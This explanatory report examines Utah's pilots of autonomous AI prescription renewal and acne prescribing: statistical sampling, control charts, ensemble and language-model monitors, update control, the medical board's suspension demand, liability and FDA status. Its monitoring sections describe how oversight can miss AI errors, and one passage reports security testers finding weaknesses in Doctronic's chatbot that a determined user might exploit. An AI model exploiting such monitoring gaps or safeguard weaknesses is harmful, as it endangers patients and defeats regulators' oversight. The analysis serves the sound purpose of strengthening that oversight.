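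Legion Health says it is building "autonomous mental healthcare" and calls the Utah program the next step. According to Constantin, the company has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas and will use its new funding to expand to more states. When Hart asked about its plans, MacWaters declined to comment on additional drugs or give a timeline for expansion. Torous said he would avoid the service for now, and that patients whose treatment plan works should probably stay with the clinician who provides it.

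## Monthly samples and incident reviews after release

In the last phase of a Utah pilot, physicians no longer read every case, so the Office learns about bad renewals from a monthly sample, software that screens the rest, or someone who reports a problem. As of early November 2026, no one had announced that any of the state's prescribing pilots had reached this phase.

### What a random sample can find

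Suppose an AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 5 of them are wrong. If physicians read a random share f of the renewals, the chance that they read at least one of the wrong ones is about:

1 − (1 − f)⁵

If five errors occur in a month, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 23% for a 5% sample and 41% for a 10% sample, the two ends of the range in Doctronic's contract. In most such months, the sample would therefore contain no errors. Reviewers also miss some of the errors they read. If they recognize 60% of them, the chances of finding at least one fall to 14% and 27%.

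The chance of catching an error grows with each monthly sample. If the AI makes five errors every month, a 10% sample has a 96% chance of including at least one within six months, but about 27 of the 30 wrong renewals would still go unread. Sampling can eventually reveal that the AI makes a certain kind of error, but it does little for the patients affected. Even a patient whose case is sampled may have finished a 30-day supply before a physician reads the case.

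A sample without errors is also weak evidence that the error rate is low. If physicians read 100 of the 1,000 renewals and find nothing wrong, the month could still contain about 28 wrong renewals (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If they read only 50 and find nothing wrong, the limit is about 56.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of cases physicians read, rather than the percentage. If they read 10% of 10,000 renewals and found no errors, that would put the error rate below about 0.3%. For a less common drug with 100 renewals, 10% is only ten cases, and the true error rate could be as high as about 25% even if all ten were correct. A minimum number of readings for each drug group would help more than a fixed percentage.

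These calculations assume random selection. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic calls for a "structured sampling approach" but doesn't specify who picks the cases or how. In its April letter to the medical board, however, the state described the sampling as random. The Office could remove any doubt by drawing the case numbers itself.

### Reading riskier cases more often

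In a stratified sample, reviewers divide the cases into groups and take a set number from each. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners and 900 are for safer drugs. Physicians who have time to review 100 renewals could take 50 from each group.

If four of the five wrong renewals are for blood thinners, the stratified sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one error, compared with 41% for a simple random sample of the same size. If all five are in the larger group, the stratified sample's chance falls to 25%. The state might accept that tradeoff because a mistake with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding.

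The results need weighting before anyone publishes an overall error rate. If physicians find 2 errors among the 50 blood thinner renewals (4%) and none among the other 50, the raw error rate is 2%. But blood thinners make up only a tenth of all renewals, so the best estimate for the whole service is 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4%.

Risk-targeted sampling selects individual cases that show warning signs, such as contradictory answers or repeated attempts to get the same drug. It can find many more errors per case reviewed, but auditors cannot apply the error rate in these cases to the rest, so they still need a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

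### Stanford's monitor for brain scans

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring. Where monitoring exists, staff usually review a small number of past cases. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices the FDA had authorized by December 2025.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM), a tool built by a Stanford group to flag AI results that need a closer look. The group tested it on a commercial AI that detects bleeding in brain scans. The hospital cannot inspect the commercial detector's inner workings, so EMM runs five separately trained submodels on the same scan and counts how many agree with the detector. The researchers trained the submodels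 on up to 18,370 scans from a public collection and tested the system on 2,919 scans from their own institution.

| | Detector correct | Detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agree | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 |

The detector was wrong in 35% of the scans where at least one of the five submodels disagreed and in 8.5% of those where all five agreed. If radiologists reread every scan with a disagreement, they would reread 45% of the scans, which contain 77% of the errors. A random sample of the same size would contain about 45% of the errors.

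The remaining 138 errors are the main weakness. By the paper's totals, 117 of them were bleeds that the detector and all five submodels missed. These cases mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like something else. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. Checking a random sample of the scans on which the models agreed would guard against this.

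Rereading 45% of scans would be too much work for most hospitals, so the researchers used a narrower rule. EMM flagged a scan if the detector reported a bleed and at most two of the five submodels agreed with it, or if the detector reported no bleed and all five disagreed with it. The researchers estimated the benefit at three possible prevalences of bleeding because 45% of the test scans showed a bleed, compared with about 17% in a recent count at their institution.

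| Scans with a bleed | Accuracy gain when detector reports a bleed | False alarms | Accuracy gain when detector reports no bleed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are relative to the detector's accuracy without EMM. A false alarm is a correct result that was flagged. The calculation assumes that radiologists correct every error in a flagged scan, which is hard to believe given the experiments on clinicians who check AI.

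Prescription renewals most resemble the "no bleed" results in the bottom row. In both cases, the AI concludes that nothing is wrong, and it is usually right because few patients have a dangerous problem. EMM helped least with the "no bleed" results, where false alarms outnumbered the gains. A similar monitor for renewals would also share the AI's blind spots. If Doctronic's AI never asked a patient about potassium supplements, five more models reading the same conversation would not have the answer either.

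The monitor may also work better for some patients than others. The policy brief by Fang and colleagues reports differences in performance by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data.

### Control charts

A regulator also needs to know whether the AI is getting worse. A control chart compares each month's result with the range that chance would normally produce. If physicians usually dispute a share p of the renewals they read, and they read n a month, the standard upper limit is:

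limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 3% and n at 100, the limit is 8.1%, so nine disputed renewals in a month would trigger an alarm. Chance alone would cause this in only about 0.3% of months. But if the true rate doubled to 6%, the probability of an alarm would still be only about 15% each month, and the average wait would be nearly seven months. With 1,000 readings a month, the limit would drop to 4.6%, and the same change would trigger an alarm in the first month about 96% of the time.

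When samples are small, a cumulative chart can raise an alarm sooner because it adds up moderate increases. Each month, the Office could add the number of disputes above four to a running total, or subtract the number below four, without letting the total fall below zero. It could investigate when the total passes eight. Months with 6, 7, 5 and 7 disputes would give totals of 2, 5, 6 and 9, so the Office would investigate in the fourth month, even though no single month had nine disputes.

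Some charts don't need physicians' readings. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking how often EMM's submodels agree with the detector over days, weeks or months, since a shift could signal a change in patients, scanners or workflow. In a renewal pilot, a sudden fall in the share of escalated cases could likewise signal a change worth investigating, though it would not prove that the AI had become less safe. Utah's slides for the medical board list assessing "model drift", a change in an AI's performance over time, only as part of a possible long-term approach to regulation.

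### A language model that reads every conversation

Under Doctronic's contract, a language model also evaluates every patient interaction, and other software looks for medication errors, dangerous drug interactions and signs that a patient is getting worse.

Even a mediocre screener could find far more errors than a random sample. Suppose 50 of 10,000 renewals are wrong, and the screener flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag about 538 cases, including 40 of the 50 errors. A random sample of 538 would include fewer than three errors on average. Physicians would read about 12 correct renewals for every wrong one flagged, and the screener would miss the other 10 errors. If physicians also read a random 500 of the unflagged cases, they would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of those 10.

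The 80% and 5% are invented, and there is little evidence on the real figures. Researchers have tested language models as monitors mainly in radiology. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues) examined a commercial detector's results on 332,809 head scans from 37 US practices and assessed ChatGPT-4 Turbo as an automated monitor. Human review of 10% of those scans would have meant reading more than 33,000. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) applies several language models to a similar task.

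This kind of check is easier in radiology, because a radiologist normally writes a report on the same scan. A language model can extract the diagnosis from the report and compare it with the detector's answer. In an autonomous renewal, no clinician has written a second opinion, so the judge has to decide from the conversation whether the AI made a mistake.

Doctronic's own urgent-care study gives some reason for caution, because the physician judged the diagnoses to be the same in 36 of the 97 cases that GPT-4 had marked as different. Comparing two written diagnoses is probably easier than noticing a question that the AI failed to ask.

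The monitoring system is also Doctronic's own product. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not specifically require it to report how many conversations the judge flags, or how often physicians agree with the flags. The Office can request this information, and it could measure the judge's miss rate with seeded errors.

### What starts an incident-driven audit

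A patient who has a bad reaction, or a pharmacist who spots an interaction, may reveal an error that no sample included. Patients can complain to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which treats their accounts as evidence for its audits. In its FAQ, the Office directs complaints about a clinician's conduct to the Division of Professional Licensing and complaints about deceptive business practices to the Division of Consumer Protection. Pharmacists can refer a renewal to one of the company's physicians, and the Office can begin an audit on its own initiative.

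Doctronic must report complaints and known harm during the pilot, then give the Office a written account of injuries, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days after the agreement ends. If the agreement expired around October 24, 2026 without an extension, that account was due by about November 23.

The contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point in the AI system, so an auditor can reconstruct why the AI renewed a drug and search for other patients with the same combination of answers. One report from a pharmacist could lead the auditor to dozens of similar renewals.

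The Office can request any relevant information in the monthly reports without first proving that Doctronic broke the contract. Depending on Doctronic's response, it can add safeguards or end the agreement.

Doctronic's contract has no automatic pause after an injury. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has adopted stricter terms for its newer pilots that diagnose and treat patients. According to the Office's FAQ, companies in those pilots must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. Once they report it, autonomous operation stops immediately and the service returns to full physician review. Applying the same rule to renewals would protect patients while the Office investigated, but it would cause some delay for everyone else.

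Incident reviews depend on someone recognizing a problem and reporting it. A patient who feels dizzy on a blood-pressure drug may blame age or the weather, and the treating doctor may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. If renewals harm ten patients and each case has a 10% chance of reaching the Office, there is a 35% chance that the Office hears of none. If hospitals rarely monitor their AI tools, many errors there probably never become incident reports either. A low incident count is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also asks a random sample of patients what happened after their renewals.

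### The security finding and the state's response

Outside security testers found weaknesses in Doctronic's chatbot in 2026. According to a March report in MedCity News (2026), Doctronic and the Office said that the findings did not reflect the AI that handles prescriptions in Utah, and that this AI operates under strict safeguards.

In its spring update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refers to a third-party report on vulnerabilities, probably the same one. After its own review, the Office judged that harm to typical users was unlikely. It announced no pause or new restrictions in the update, but said it could require changes if the risks it observed justified them.

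Doctronic's contract covers only prescription renewals and excludes the other services on the company's website, so a weakness in the public chatbot is not necessarily a breach of contract. But if the chatbot and the renewal system share a model or safety software, a weakness in one is a good reason to test the other. The Office did not say in its update whether anyone had repeated the tests on the renewal system.

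The conclusion about typical users is reasonable for phase one, when a physician must approve every prescription. It is less reassuring for autonomous operation, because one determined user could then obtain a drug without a physician seeing the request. The Office could have independent testers examine the renewal system before any medication group enters phase two.

### What an update does to earlier results

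An agreement rate describes the version of the AI that physicians reviewed. If Doctronic changes the model, its instructions or its clinical rules, the old rate is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike. Even a small change can matter, since a company that shortens the medical history to save patients time might accidentally remove the question that revealed a drug interaction.

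Doctronic's contract anticipates regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and allows the company to use clinical outcomes to train the AI. It also requires checks that the software is intact, which can detect tampering but cannot show that an approved update is safe. The contract does not require a new round of physician review after an update, so a medication group could qualify for autonomous operation with one version of the AI and keep that status with a later one.

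Running the new version on cases that physicians have already reviewed is an inexpensive test. If it changed none of 1,250 earlier decisions, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.24% on the rate of changed decisions in similar cases. If it changed 20, physicians could examine them. However, stored cases contain answers to the old version's questions, so a new version that asks different questions also needs testing on fresh conversations, preferably with a physician checking each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

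The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025, updated February 2026) recommends that doctors ask, before adopting a tool, who will monitor its performance and how the organization using it will review and approve updates. A hospital can refuse or delay a vendor's update. In the Utah pilot, however, Doctronic both makes the AI and provides the service, so any outside check has to come from the state.

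The FDA has a more formal method for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended updates in advance, and the agency reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the recommended contents: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

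The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A manufacturer with a plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some changes still require a new submission.

Utah could write similar terms into its agreements. A correction to a drug-interaction list might need only a test on stored cases, with a pass mark set in advance. A new underlying model might return every medication group to pre-issuance review for a fixed number of prescriptions. The plan would also need to cover changes to the software that screens conversations, since a less sensitive screener would flag fewer errors and make the AI look safer.

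## The Utah Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The Board, made up mostly of physicians and physician assistants, advises the state on licensing and discipline. The state refused the next day. The two sides disagreed about who should decide whether an AI is ready to renew prescriptions, and about how much patient information the AI needs.

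### The Board's objections

In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The Board dated the agreement to January 6, when the state announced the pilot, but the parties had signed it in October. Officials therefore had more than ten weeks to tell the Board.

The Board's medical objection was that every refill requires a new assessment. Someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, decide whether the dose is still right, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this, the Board wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Board, gave the example of a blood thinner, which can be safe when a doctor prescribes it but become dangerous if the patient develops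 a stomach ulcer.

Doctronic, by contrast, described renewals as a "lower risk patient encounter", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Each description fits some of the drugs on the company's list. Renewing an allergy medicine mostly confirms an earlier decision, while renewing a blood thinner can require a new one.

Board members had already questioned Zach Boyd, the Office's director, at their March meeting. KUER reports that several of them thought the pilot amounted to practicing medicine without a license. Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt out, because the service is offered directly to patients. A doctor who wants to examine a patient before renewing a prescription therefore cannot stop Doctronic from renewing it.

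Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) describes the Board as claiming to be the body best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care, meaning the care a competent clinician would give in the same situation. The Board claimed less in the letter itself, where it cited its members' decades of experience and asked that "professionals with medical backgrounds" review every proposal in advance. The state could reply that it had already arranged such a review.

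### The state's reply

The Utah Department of Commerce responded to the board in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), signed by Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the Division of Professional Licensing. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They also pointed to the pilot's narrow scope. They considered the pilot to be already operating "safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one.

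The last argument is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it stops applying when phase two begins. It also doesn't fully address the objection from Board members that no one was seeing the patient, since a physician who reads the AI's notes doesn't see the patient either.

The claim about earlier consultation is hard to assess. KUER notes that the letter did not state the experts' overall conclusions, and that the Department did not immediately answer questions about them. In its May 6 memorandum, the Office said that several Utah-licensed physicians or pharmacists had evaluated the drug list, and that the state had removed the medicines they considered too risky. Yet the heart-rhythm drug flecainide was still on the list at launch. The Office proposed removing it after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about such drugs. This is the best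 evidence that consulting the Board earlier would have made the pilot safer.

Boyd and Steinagel also objected to the Board's procedure, because state law requires such letters to come out of public meetings. The Utah Medical Board (2026) addressed this objection on May 21 by voting unanimously to ratify the letter. At least two members who had not signed it attended. The Board also voted to meet with the Office about how to regulate the pilots.

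According to the minutes of that June 18 meeting (Utah Medical Board, 2026), a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said it had guidance on AI as a tool for clinicians but none on autonomous use. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the Board, said the discussion had started with how to introduce AI when it should have started with whether to. Smith asked whether the Board could propose a joint working group, and a state official asked for the names of interested members. The minutes record no vote to create the group, and as of December 2026 it was unconfirmed whether the group had formally met.

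The Board gained some influence over later pilots. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Boyd said Board members had been included in developing the acne pilot. HealthDay reported that a physician chosen by the Board would oversee that pilot's prescription reviews. But the Board cannot veto a pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* describes a new group of outside experts who review proposals, and states that the Office decides whether each pilot goes ahead.

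### Does the AI need the patient's record?

Critics of the pilot had also objected that Doctronic's AI could renew drugs without the patient's electronic health record. The AI relies on the patient's answers and on Surescripts, which shows what pharmacies have dispensed. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said these sources leave out lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies, hospital discharge summaries and doctors' notes. Surescripts may also show a prescription as active after a doctor has told the patient to stop taking the drug.

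The Office compared three policies.

| Option | Requirement | If the patient declines |
|---|---|---|
| A | The AI may renew only if Doctronic can retrieve the record or the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment | No AI renewal |
| B | Doctronic must recommend retrieving the record or booking the free appointment, and record the reason if the patient refuses | The AI may still renew |
| C | No new requirement | The AI may still renew |

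It recommended Option B, partly because many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record. Emergency doctors often lack one, as do many telehealth services. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve refills with little individual review. In Utah, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a noncontrolled drug without the prescriber's approval. Requiring the record would therefore hold Doctronic to a higher standard than several existing services.

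The Office acknowledged that this was "not a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Records also matter most in long-term illness, the area Doctronic serves, because the right dose can depend on gradual changes in kidney function or blood pressure. The comparison shows that Doctronic's information would be no worse than that of some existing services, but those services may also make avoidable mistakes.

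The Office also warned that Option A would exclude some of the patients who could benefit most, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. People without a provider could still qualify by accepting the free appointment, so the policy would exclude only those who could not or would not use either route. The Office did not estimate how many there would be.

The Office also argued that the formulary already excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring, but its proposals at the end of the same memorandum weaken this claim. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all increase the risk of bleeding, would need current lab results on file before Doctronic releases a refill, a physician visit after about 90 days, and a physician's review twice a year after that. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the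 first refill and a visit at 90 days. Those on long-term prednisone would need a visit at 60 days and then every quarter.

The proposal as a whole is stricter than Option B because it requires some clinical information for the riskier drugs. This is a sensible compromise, since a missing lab result matters much more for some drugs than for others. By June, Utah had listed better record requirements and a clearer process for certain drugs among its changes to the pilot, but did not say whether it had adopted every proposal.

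The Office's final reason for choosing Option B was that it would produce data on the safety of AI renewals and on the obstacles to sharing records. But under Option B, a patient who wants to keep taking a drug their doctor has stopped has a good reason to refuse access to their record, so the patients who decline may include some of those whose records matter most.

### When the AI and the reviewer are both wrong

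The Office also defended Option B by saying that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one. That review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the physician may be missing the same information the AI is missing.

Suppose a man has taken sertraline for depression for two years. Last month, another clinic diagnosed him with bipolar disorder, which means sertraline could trigger mania. He doesn't mention the diagnosis, and his pharmacy history looks normal. The AI renews the drug, and the physician reads the same answers and agrees. Both decisions are correct given the information available, and the case counts as a success.

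Errors of this kind have almost no effect on the agreement rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 AI renewals are unsafe. In 10, the patient's answers contain a warning sign, and in the other 20, the only warning is in the health record. A reviewer who catches every visible problem and makes no needless objections will agree with 990 renewals, or 99%. If the company then improves the AI to escalate those 10 cases, agreement on the remaining 990 rises to 100%, but 20 of them, about 2%, are still unsafe.

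A second physician who read the same file would not help. The two physicians would agree with each other as often as with the AI, so the comparison with human disagreement would also look excellent. Smith similarly warned at the May meeting that the AI's interpretation can be only as good as the information it receives, and that patients may leave out part of their history by accident or on purpose.

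Reviewers can sometimes tell that information is missing. Doctronic's physicians, for example, asked for lab results in some cases. Reviewers can notice a gap when they know which information to expect, such as a regular blood test, but not when they have no reason to suspect a new diagnosis.

The Office could measure the problem with a two-step review. A physician would first decide using only the information the AI had, then open the full record and decide again. If the record changed the decision in 8 of 200 approved renewals, about 4% of such approvals would depend on missing information (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 8%). Option B would make this review possible for patients who agree to share their records, although the rate might be higher among those who refuse.

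### Reviewers on the company's payroll

Doctronic employs the reviewing physicians, so it can influence the results without asking anyone to approve a bad renewal. It decides how long reviewers have for each case, what guidance they follow and whose contracts it extends. Physicians who dislike the AI's work may also leave, so the remaining reviewers may be more favorable to it.

The bias could also be against the AI. Physicians who review renewals may have less work once the AI acts alone, which could make them less willing to approve its decisions. They also have a reason to be careful because their names are on the prescriptions, while an outside evaluator may have no comparable liability for a mistaken approval. A bias toward approval still seems more likely, but its size is unknown without an outside comparison.

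Outside reviewers would remove the company's influence over individual judgments, provided the company does not choose them. They would still need the patient's record to find errors that Doctronic's own physicians could not see. The independent review of Doctronic's data and the state's new network of evaluators could meet both conditions, but the pool of experts is small. Mark Sendak, who heads the health AI company Vega Health, advised the Board at its June meeting and is on the Office's list of advisers. Stevens also quotes him explaining the evaluators' role in October. Such overlap is common in a new field, but it makes public disclosure of evaluators' clients and funding more important.

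Publishing case counts for each drug group and the exact definition of agreement would let outsiders check Doctronic's results. But they could not tell whether a particular renewal was medically right, and privacy law limits how much of each case the state can publish.

In its April reply, the Utah Department of Commerce invited the Board to review agreement rates and escalation figures. Access to a random sample of complete case files would be more useful, because Board members could then look for mistakes that both the AI and the company's physician had missed.

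Physicians on the Board also have their own interests. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI, told the Associated Press in the article KSL published that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Such fears may explain some of the opposition, but they don't affect whether flecainide was safe to include. A panel of Board members and outside pharmacists, reviewing cases the Office chooses at random, would reduce the influence of any one group.

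### Who pays for a mistake

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, examined the pilot in a March commentary for JAMA Health Forum. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she praised the pilot's safeguards and thought it deserved careful analysis. But she questioned who would be accountable for errors, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability.

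The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported the same problem in its May memorandum. Doctronic's terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient paying $4 for each monthly renewal would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200.

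The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause. It also wanted the company to stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals and to lift the cap for claims about those renewals. The state's June slides list updated terms among the changes to the pilot. If Doctronic adopted all the proposals, the new terms resolve Mello's specific objection.

An injured patient could still find it hard to win a malpractice case, because the patient usually has to show that someone's care fell below the accepted standard, and no established standard exists for software that prescribes alone. The company could argue that many human doctors would have renewed the drug with the same information, which is close to the Office's own argument for Option B. The named physician could reply that they never saw the case. A rule that holds the company responsible for its AI's decisions as if an employed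 physician had made them would avoid much of this uncertainty.

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports Mello's other concerns, that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The Office has since partly addressed these concerns by publishing early data and starting an outside review.

She also warned that patients could miss preventive care, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring them in for other checks. Patients without a regular doctor do not have such visits anyway, and Doctronic's contract requires periodic appointments. But those appointments can be by telehealth, where a clinician may be unable to do the physical examination or test that an office visit would include.

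### Widening scope

Mello compared the pilot to the camel's nose in the tent, a small step that makes larger ones hard to resist. The state can reasonably answer that each agreement is temporary and covers one company, and that the Office can end it at any time. One purpose of the program is to expand the use of AI if the evidence is good.

Utah's program has expanded faster than its first prescribing pilot, Doctronic's, has advanced. The state signed Legion's agreement in March and announced three more clinical pilots in October, though there was no public sign that Doctronic had left phase one. The state also told the Board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. The phases limit what one company's AI may do, but no similar rule requires the state to see results from one pilot before approving a riskier one.

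The newer agreements include some corrections. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that August AI's refill pilot will have outside evaluators, better access to health records, stronger accountability for the company and a formula for ranking drugs by risk. Boyd described these as lessons from the earlier pilot. Unless Doctronic reached phase two without an announcement, they all come from a period when physicians checked every renewal, so they offer little evidence about what happens when the AI acts alone.

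By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted health care AI sandboxes and seven more states were considering them, according to BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). Opposition has also spread. In May, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the Board's call for suspension. In a July letter published by Public Citizen (2026), 11 organizations urged the Federation of State Medical Boards to press its members to oppose AI renewal systems until further review.

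The American College of Physicians took a narrower position, urging the Board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without "clear, independently validated evidence" of safety and effectiveness. This demand is easier to defend than suspending phase one, because it lets the state keep collecting data while physicians can still stop a bad renewal.

### Should an AI need a license?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has effectively given a medical license to something that is not human. He told the Associated Press that he thinks AI should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who train and take tests for years before they practice, though he does not oppose AI prescribing. He compared the situation to the early 20th century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national requirements.

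Utah has considered a similar idea, listing licensure among its possible long-term models in the June slides. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would handle enforcement afterward. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. Bressman wants licensing to make entry more demanding, whereas the institute presumably sees it as a legal route to market. Licensing could serve either aim, depending on how hard the test is.

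The main difficulty with Bressman's proposal is that no one has yet shown which test predicts safe renewals, and finding out may require pilots. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Utah wanted innovators to proceed without "waiting years and years" for government, while still managing risks to the public. A temporary agreement may also be easier to withdraw than a license, since professionals can usually contest losing a license. Licensed software would need retesting after every major update.

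Bressman's criticism of the launch is harder to answer. He said Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the service opened. Doctronic could have tested its AI on several thousand past renewals and compared its decisions with the full records, including any later harm. This would have put no patient at risk. It could not have shown how patients would answer the AI's questions, but it might have revealed which drugs were unsafe to renew without a record.

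### The FDA's position

The FDA regulates medical devices, while states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, but Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the AI meets the federal definition of a device. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that other medical experts also want the FDA to regulate it as one.

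In July 2026, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging medical innovation while keeping safety central to its decisions. The AP also reported that the agency planned a hands-off approach under the current administration. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

The FDA had therefore neither approved the pilot nor moved to stop it. As of December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether the agency's position had changed since July. Aaron is concerned that patients currently have neither state nor federal protection, because Utah has waived some of its own rules and the FDA is not enforcing federal ones. He wants the state to suspend and redesign the program. If the FDA decided to regulate prescribing software as a device, Utah could not waive the federal requirements,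 and the decision could affect Legion and the newer pilots as well as Doctronic.

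## Nolla Health and the October 2026 pilots: from renewals to first prescriptions

Nolla Health's AI can prescribe an acne medicine that the patient has never taken, whereas Doctronic's and Legion's may only renew drugs that a clinician has already chosen. Utah announced the Nolla pilot on October 5, 2026, along with a prescription refill pilot from August AI and a pelvic floor therapy pilot from Expect Fitness. It also announced agreements with two major health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI in the future.

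The Office publishes the signed agreements on its Authorized AI Pilots page. *Meet Your New AI Doctor* (The Gold Report, 2026) dates Nolla's agreement to September 22, but no stronger source confirms this. Nolla opened the service in Utah on October 5, and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the end date as October 5, 2027.

### From face scan to prescription

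Nolla Health (2025) had already launched an acne app in more than 40 US states, with clinicians reviewing the treatment plans. In Utah, the AI can eventually issue the prescription itself.

Patients must be adults living in Utah. According to The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients prove their identity, give consent, complete a medical questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, which takes 10 to 15 minutes. The AI scores the acne from clear to severe, then uses the score and the patient's health details to pick one of eight topical medicines, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Holland & Knight report that the AI may also renew these prescriptions and order compounded medicines, which a pharmacy mixes for the patient.

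The app costs $4.99 a month, and compounded medicines cost about $50 a month more. Patients check in weekly after treatment starts, and those who don't improve go to a clinician.

The AI may not prescribe oral drugs, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires "hard stops", fixed rules that make the system block or escalate patients who are minors, are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne or organ impairment, or have a known reason to avoid the drug. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also lists patients with weakened immune systems. The AI refers the patient to a physician if its confidence in its recommendation is too low, according to 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*.

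The hard stop for severity is weak because it depends on the AI's own reading of the photographs. It applies to scores above 3.5 on a standard scale from 0 to 4. If the AI scores a severe case at 3, the stop does not apply unless a physician notices the mistake.

### The three stages

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it | Four weeks |
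| Two | Next 400 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Three | Everyone after that | At least 10% of cases each month, plus every escalation and reported side effect | None reported |

To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops. The Pulse of NH, citing Nolla, reports that it also needs written approval from the state and no serious adverse events.

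HealthDay reports 400 patients in stage two, while KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology report 500, which is probably the running total for the first two stages. ASCO AI in Oncology also describes daily reviews in stage two and weekly samples in stage three, but the state's FAQ lists weekly reviews followed by monthly samples.

The length of stage one is also uncertain. The FAQ requires good results "across hundreds of cases" before retrospective review begins, and 100 patients would supply hundreds only if most had several prescriptions. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, which cites the agreement, calls 100 patients a minimum, so the stage may run longer.

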